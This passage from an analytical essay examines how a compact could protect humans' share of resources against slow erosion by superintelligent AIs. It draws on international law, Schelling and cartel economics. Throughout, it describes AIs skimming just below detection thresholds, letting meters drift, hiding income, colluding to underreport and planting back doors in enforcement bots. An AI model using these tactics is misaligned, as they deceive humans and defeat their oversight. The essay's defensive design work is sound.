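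Gradual erosion is probably more likely with many AIs than with one. Many AIs can copy one another's excuses, leave enforcement to others, or stop contributing because they fear falling behind. A dominant AI could simply take the whole share if it didn't care about humans. If it did care, it could keep delivering the share for as long as its goals and its control over its subordinates lasted. People who had no idea what AIs would want should probably prefer several of roughly equal strength, even though humans might then lose a little every year. A dominant AI would be the better choice only with very good evidence that it wanted humans to keep their share and would go on wanting it.

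| Condition | Safer world | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIs' goals are uncertain and vary independently | A few AIs | At least one is likely to be willing to pay for the whole share |
| Any single AI could ruin the share, and policing is weak | One dominant AI | Each extra AI adds another possible thief |
| Humans own useful things that they can move | Many AIs with separate territories | Humans can leave, which limits how much each AI takes |
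| Many AIs can reach the same human property | One dominant AI, if it is patient and wants what humans produce | An AI with no rivals gains by leaving humans enough to keep producing |
| Protecting humans greatly slows an AI's growth | One dominant AI that wants to protect them | It has no rivals to fall behind |
| All AIs must give up the same fraction of income, and they enforce this | Many AIs | Payers don't fall behind, and rivals can still punish theft |
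| The compact's wording is unclear, and AIs correct one another's interpretations | Many AIs | One AI's error affects only part of the share |
| The compact's wording is unclear, and AIs copy the cheapest interpretation | One dominant AI whose interpretation is generous and stable | No rival can start a race towards narrower interpretations |

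## How a share could be written and guarded against slow loss

The guarantors could not agree on whether a delivery of 97 units after a solar storm was a breach. Their task would have been easier if the compact had settled the question beforehand. Good wording can't make an unwilling AI enforce a promise, but it can let every possible guarantor see the same loss at the same time and stop an AI from explaining away each loss separately.

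### Measuring from the original grant

Suppose the human share shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year, and inspectors measure it with a typical error of 1 per cent. If they compare each reading with the previous year's, the errors in the two readings are usually larger than the change between them, so no year stands out. If they instead compare each reading with the 100 units in the compact, the loss reaches twice the typical error in the fifth year. It is about 5 per cent after ten years, far more than measurement error would explain, and 39 per cent after a hundred.

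The baseline also determines how much loss a tolerance clause allows. A compact might sensibly forgive shortfalls of up to 1 per cent, since machines fail. If the clause measures shortfalls against the previous year's delivery, an AI can cut deliveries by another 1 per cent every year, indefinitely. If it measures them against the original grant, the AI can never withhold more than 1 per cent of that grant in any year.

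None of this works unless the instruments stay accurate. An AI that maintained the meters could let their calibration slip by 0.5 per cent a year, and they would go on reading 100 while the real amount fell. Humans and several rival AIs would each need their own instruments and their own copy of the first readings. A fixed baseline also slows down legitimate changes. People who move into orbit may want less farmland and more computing power, and they would have to amend the compact instead of letting practice drift. The delay is probably worth accepting, because the accepted meaning of a promise narrows as practice drifts.

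Humans who discover a loss late also need to be able to claim for it, so a compact could provide that claims do not expire. The Oneidas lost in 2005 partly because they had waited so long, but the International Court of Justice was more forgiving in a dispute over the Pacific island of Nauru. Australia had helped to administer Nauru until 1968 and argued that a claim about that period came decades too late. According to the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001), the court rejected the argument but said it would make sure the delay did not prejudice Australia. The two countries settled in 1993.

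Compensation also depends on the baseline. If an AI wears the share down from 100 units to 60 and then seizes the rest, a valuation from the day before the seizure covers only 60. An arbitration tribunal avoided this problem when a Canadian company, Crystallex, lost its investment in Venezuelan gold through a series of government measures. According to IISD's *Crystallex International Corporation v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2016), the tribunal treated Venezuela's denial of a permit as the first step and valued the investment as of the day before, 13 April 2008. But an early date does not always favour the victim, and Venezuela itself had argued for this one.

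### Counting small acts together

Inspectors who find a large total loss still have to show that it breaks a rule. International law has a rule of roughly the right kind in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, adopted in 2001. Under Article 15 (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001), a state can commit a breach through a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs when the series has gone far enough, and it then extends back to the first act, so early acts that seemed too small to respond to become part of the violation.

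The Commission's commentary in *State responsibility* limits the rule to obligations that concern a pattern of conduct as such, as the ban on apartheid does. A treaty that only forbids each taking does not gain a cumulative rule when there are many takings. So the compact would have to make the total a breach, for example by providing that humans may never lose more than 3 per cent of the original grant, whatever the reasons. An AI that took 0.5 per cent of the grant each year would cross that threshold in the seventh year.

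Article 15 also deals with acts by a single state. If the compact copied it and gave each of ten AIs its own allowance of 3 units, together they could take 29 units while each stayed just below its limit. The threshold should therefore apply to the whole share, or be set at the same percentage of what each AI owes. An AI that replaces another should inherit its predecessor's running total, or each new model would start from zero.

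Arbitrators have used Article 15 in disputes over creeping expropriation, in which a government takes an investment through a series of steps. The German company Siemens had a contract to run Argentina's identity-card and immigration systems. After a change of government, Argentina pressed for new terms, suspended both main parts of the project, failed to make the necessary agreements with its provinces and finally ended the contract by decree in 2001. In the 2007 award published by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, the tribunal considered these steps together. It held that each step in such a process must do some harm but need not be significant or illegal by itself, and it compared the last one to the straw that breaks the camel's back. It judged the measures by their effect, not by whether Argentina had intended to expropriate. A compact that judged harm by effect in the same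 way would cover an AI that let its solar collectors drift into Earth's sunlight through neglect.

The award gives only limited support for counting small acts. The tribunal thought the decree would have been an expropriation even without the earlier steps, and that the earlier steps might not have been one without the decree. If a government stops before the act that tips the balance, there is no expropriation. Siemens's own conduct was also at issue. According to IISD's *Siemens v. Argentina*, Argentina later sought to reopen the case on the ground that the company had won the contract through bribery, and Siemens pleaded guilty to breaches of the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 2008.

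A series of small acts can also serve as evidence. The Commission notes in its commentary that a single discriminatory act may be unlawful even if a lawyer needs many similar acts to prove that it was discriminatory. Similarly, one shortfall after a storm proves little. But if honest errors are as likely to favour humans as AIs, the chance that twenty independent errors would all favour the AIs is about one in a million.

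The Articles also have useful rules on excuses. Under Article 23, a state can plead an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes performance impossible, unless it helped cause the event or had accepted the risk. Under Article 27, the duty returns once the event is over, and the state may still owe compensation. A compact could go further and make AIs deliver every missing unit later, with interest, whatever the cause. A solar storm would then delay a delivery without reducing the share, and an AI would gain much less by inventing one. Article 20 excuses an act to which the injured state has validly consented, but only within the limits of that consent. Humans would want the compact to add that silence is never consent.

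All of this assumes a tribunal that can make the loser pay. Crystallex could not force Venezuela to pay its award of just over $1.2 billion, so it went to the courts of a third country, and a US federal court confirmed the award in *Crystallex International Corporation v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela*. Humans would need a similar third party, probably a rival AI that could seize property belonging to the AI that took the units. The Articles provide for claims by states other than the injured one, and a compact could likewise let any AI that signed it bring a claim for humans. That would remove the objection that the dispute was none of the AI's business, but it would not give the AI a reason to act.

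### Clear lines and flexible standards

A running total works best for losses that someone can count. For other losses, a line that nobody may cross is often easier to defend. In extracts from *Arms and Influence* in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling considers why armies in the Second World War did not use gas. "No gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Some intermediate rule might have been fairer, but each side could only guess which one the other would propose. Rivers and national borders work the same way. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River, which is also a national border.

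For Earth's sunlight, the equivalent of "no gas" is "no collectors between Earth and the Sun". Anyone with a good telescope could check it, and rival AIs would not need to discuss what it meant. Under a rule against "unreasonable shading", they could argue about every collector.

The line can also be drawn some distance from what it protects. If the gap in a Dyson swarm is twice as wide as Earth, the swarm's owner gives up four times as much sunlight as with an Earth-sized gap, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. A collector that strays into the gap then reveals a problem before Earth loses any light. But humans would have to treat the outer edge as seriously as Earth itself, even though they would lose nothing when an AI crossed it. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argues that a homeland "wants an absolute definition", and that protectorates and gradations of citizenship make it harder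 to call the whole territory inviolable. If a compact accepted a few collectors in the outer zone, humans would already have given up that zone.

It is also easier to forbid something than to demand it. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop an adversary from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make an adversary act. A deterrent threat can wait until someone crosses the line, while a compellent one needs a deadline and a definition of how much is enough. If humans receive their 100 units as yearly deliveries, an AI can reduce the share by doing slightly less, and someone then has to compel it to do more. An AI would have to seize the land and power stations if humans held those themselves. *Salami Tactics* similarly advises American policymakers to leave the decision to escalate with the aggressor.

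Clear lines have drawbacks. An AI can respect the sunlight gap and still cut off the water supply, or build something just outside the line that makes the land inside less useful. Machines will also cross lines by accident when they break. The line will soon mean little if humans overlook every accident, but nobody will take the rule seriously if it treats each one as war. One solution is to give the AI a short period, perhaps a week, to remove a stray collector, and to count only a missed deadline as a breach. To cover harm done without crossing a line, the compact would probably still need a broad standard, such as a ban on making the share harder to use, and a court to apply it. This standard would be easier to erode than a clear line, so nothing essential to survival should depend on it.

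A guarantor also finds it harder to ignore a violation when the line is clear. When the Berlin Wall went up, the United States had some commitment in East Berlin, but it was poorly defined. Schelling recalls that the American government had to argue afterwards that the wall had not violated its essential rights. Some of its supporters were disappointed, but the government did not have to fight. An AI that had promised to defend humans' "essential interests" could make the same argument.

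### A quantity, an index or a fraction

Drafters who measure from the original grant must still decide what should stay constant. A fixed quantity is the easiest to check, because humans need only measure what reaches them, but it does not protect them from dilution.

A share written as a fraction of the economy grows with it. One ten-thousandth of an economy of 1 million units is 100 units at the start, but if the economy doubles every ten years, it comes to 102,400 units after a century. To check the share, humans would have to know the size of the whole AI economy, including parts that no person could visit or understand. If AIs hid half of what they produced, humans would receive half their share even though every delivery matched the accounts. The amount would also fall if the economy shrank, perhaps below what people need to live.

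As a compromise, the compact might use an index to raise a money payment with the price of food and energy, or to raise deliveries with the number of people. But small errors in an index compound. If a price index understates inflation by 0.5 per cent a year, after a century the payment will buy about 61 of the original 100 units. That is the same 39 per cent loss as before, but this time the AI has made every payment in full. Whoever compiles the index could cause such an error by swapping one food for another or by overstating how much better this year's machines are. With an index based on population, uploads could copy themselves and claim more resources if they counted as people.

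Simple figures may also last longer than carefully calculated ones. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* quotes Schelling's observation that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something crude, such as equal shares or shares proportional to population. Someone who demands 52.3 per cent of a pie has to explain why 51 would not do. "All the sunlight that reaches Earth" and "one ten-thousandth" are likewise somewhat easier to defend than 0.0137 per cent. If an AI talked humans down from 100 units to 99, there would be no obvious reason to stop at 99.

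A compact could combine two of these methods by guaranteeing humans all of Earth's land and sunlight, plus one ten-thousandth of all AI income. If AIs cheated on the income, humans would still have Earth, which they could check for themselves. Rival AIs might check the income. If all of them had to pay the same fraction, one that hid its income would grow slightly faster than the others, so the others would have a reason to look for it. That reason would be very slight at one ten-thousandth, and the AIs could also agree to underreport together.

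### How sensitive the trigger should be

Even under a well-written compact, some readings will be doubtful. If inspectors can measure the share only to within about 1 per cent, someone has to choose how low a reading must be before guarantors respond.

Economists have studied this problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to limit production and keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but can't see what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that customers are buying less. The firms choose a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period before resuming the agreement. The cartel holds together if a firm's gain from producing slightly too much is no larger than its expected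 loss from making that return to competition slightly more likely.

In this model nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this and fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices. In one of Green and Porter's examples, there is a 2.5 per cent chance each week that the price falls low enough to trigger a price war, which lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time fighting. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Such price wars helped keep the cartel going, though an outsider might have taken them as a sign that it was failing.

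The same reasoning applies to the human share. Suppose an AI owes 100 units, the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a low reading sets off a punishment that harms the AI by H. If the AI holds back a very small amount, its risk of punishment rises by that amount times f, the height of the bell curve at the trigger. It gains nothing by doing so if

H ≥ 1/f.

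| Reading that triggers punishment | False alarms if the AI delivers everything | Harm needed to deter slight skimming |
|---|---|---|
| Below 99 units | One in 6 years | 4.1 units |
| Below 98 units | One in 44 years | 18.5 units |
| Below 97 units | One in 740 years | 226 units |

A sensitive trigger leads guarantors to punish an innocent AI every few years. A loose trigger almost never does, but it permits skimming unless the punishment is severe. If guarantors cannot harm the AI by at least about 2.5 units, no trigger deters slight skimming.

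If guarantors can impose severe punishments, rare severe punishments are better than frequent mild ones. An honest AI loses an average of 0.66 units a year to false alarms with a trigger at 99 units, but 0.30 with a trigger at 97, even though each punishment is then more than fifty times as harsh. *Green Porter Model and APS1986* (yyasuda, 2010) quotes the economist David Pearce, who explains that a wider trigger with milder punishment is usually less efficient because it distinguishes good behaviour from bad less accurately.

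More accurate meters help even more. If their typical error falls from 1 unit to a tenth of a unit, guarantors can keep the same rate of false alarms with a tenth of the punishment. A trigger at 99.8 units would then need a punishment of under 2 units instead of 18.5. Since humans may struggle to find anyone willing to punish an AI severely, they should probably use what influence they have to get accurate meters.

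The punishment should also grow with the shortfall. With a fixed punishment of 20 units, an AI that took 30 would still gain 10. Green and Porter mention that firms could likewise make a price war longer when the price has fallen further.

The firms in the model have to punish everyone because they can't tell who cheated. Humans would face the same difficulty if ten AIs contributed to one pool and only the total was visible. Green and Porter note that firms that divide a market by territory would quickly catch a trespasser, so nobody would trespass. Similarly, each AI could be responsible for a particular orbit or power station with its own meter. But if that AI failed, nobody else would have a duty to replace what it owed.

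A cartel's punishment enforces itself, since each firm does best by competing once the others start to. An embargo on humans' behalf lacks this advantage, because each guarantor would gain by trading quietly with the accused AI. After a false alarm, the guarantors might all believe the AI was innocent, which would make them even less willing to continue the embargo.

### AIs built to enforce the compact

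If guarantors might be unwilling to punish a violation, the punishment could be made automatic, for example through Assadi's treaty bot, which the parties would build together. The bot could contain a back door, and *The case for AI property rights* points out that less sophisticated parties might be unable to design such a system or inspect it properly. In a compact with superintelligent AIs, humans would be the least sophisticated party by far. Sharing the code would not necessarily help, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and are more like brains than software with provable behaviour.

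Rival AIs could inspect the treaty bot on humans' behalf, and they would look hard for any flaw that gave one AI an advantage over another. They would have much less reason to look for a flaw that harmed only humans, such as rounding deliveries slightly in the AIs' favor. Hanson's condition of one law for everyone would help here too, if the same code also measured deliveries between AIs and nobody could change it for only humans or only AIs.

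A treaty bot also has to be strong enough to punish the AIs it supervises, because a weaker one could only report what they have done. If it is stronger than all of them together, it is a dominant AI, and the human share depends on its goals and how it interprets the compact. A bot of intermediate strength could work if it needed the support of most AIs to act against one of them, though that brings back the problem of persuading them to help.

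A simpler device might be safer because humans could understand it. Each AI could deposit a bond, which it would forfeit automatically if its meter read too low. In the example above, a bond of 20 units with a trigger at 98 units would deter slight skimming, and an honest AI would lose about half a unit a year to false alarms. Nobody would need to organise an embargo. If a rival AI received the forfeited units, it would have a reason to insist on payment.

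That rival would also have a reason to falsify the reading, so it should not control the meter. A bond is also only as safe as the party that holds it. The Siemens subsidiary had given Argentina a $20 million performance bond, and IISD reports that the tribunal had to order Argentina to return it. Humans could spread the bond among several competing AIs, which would make it harder for any one of them to keep it or give it back improperly. But if all the holders sided with the AI that had taken the units, the bond would be worth nothing to humans.
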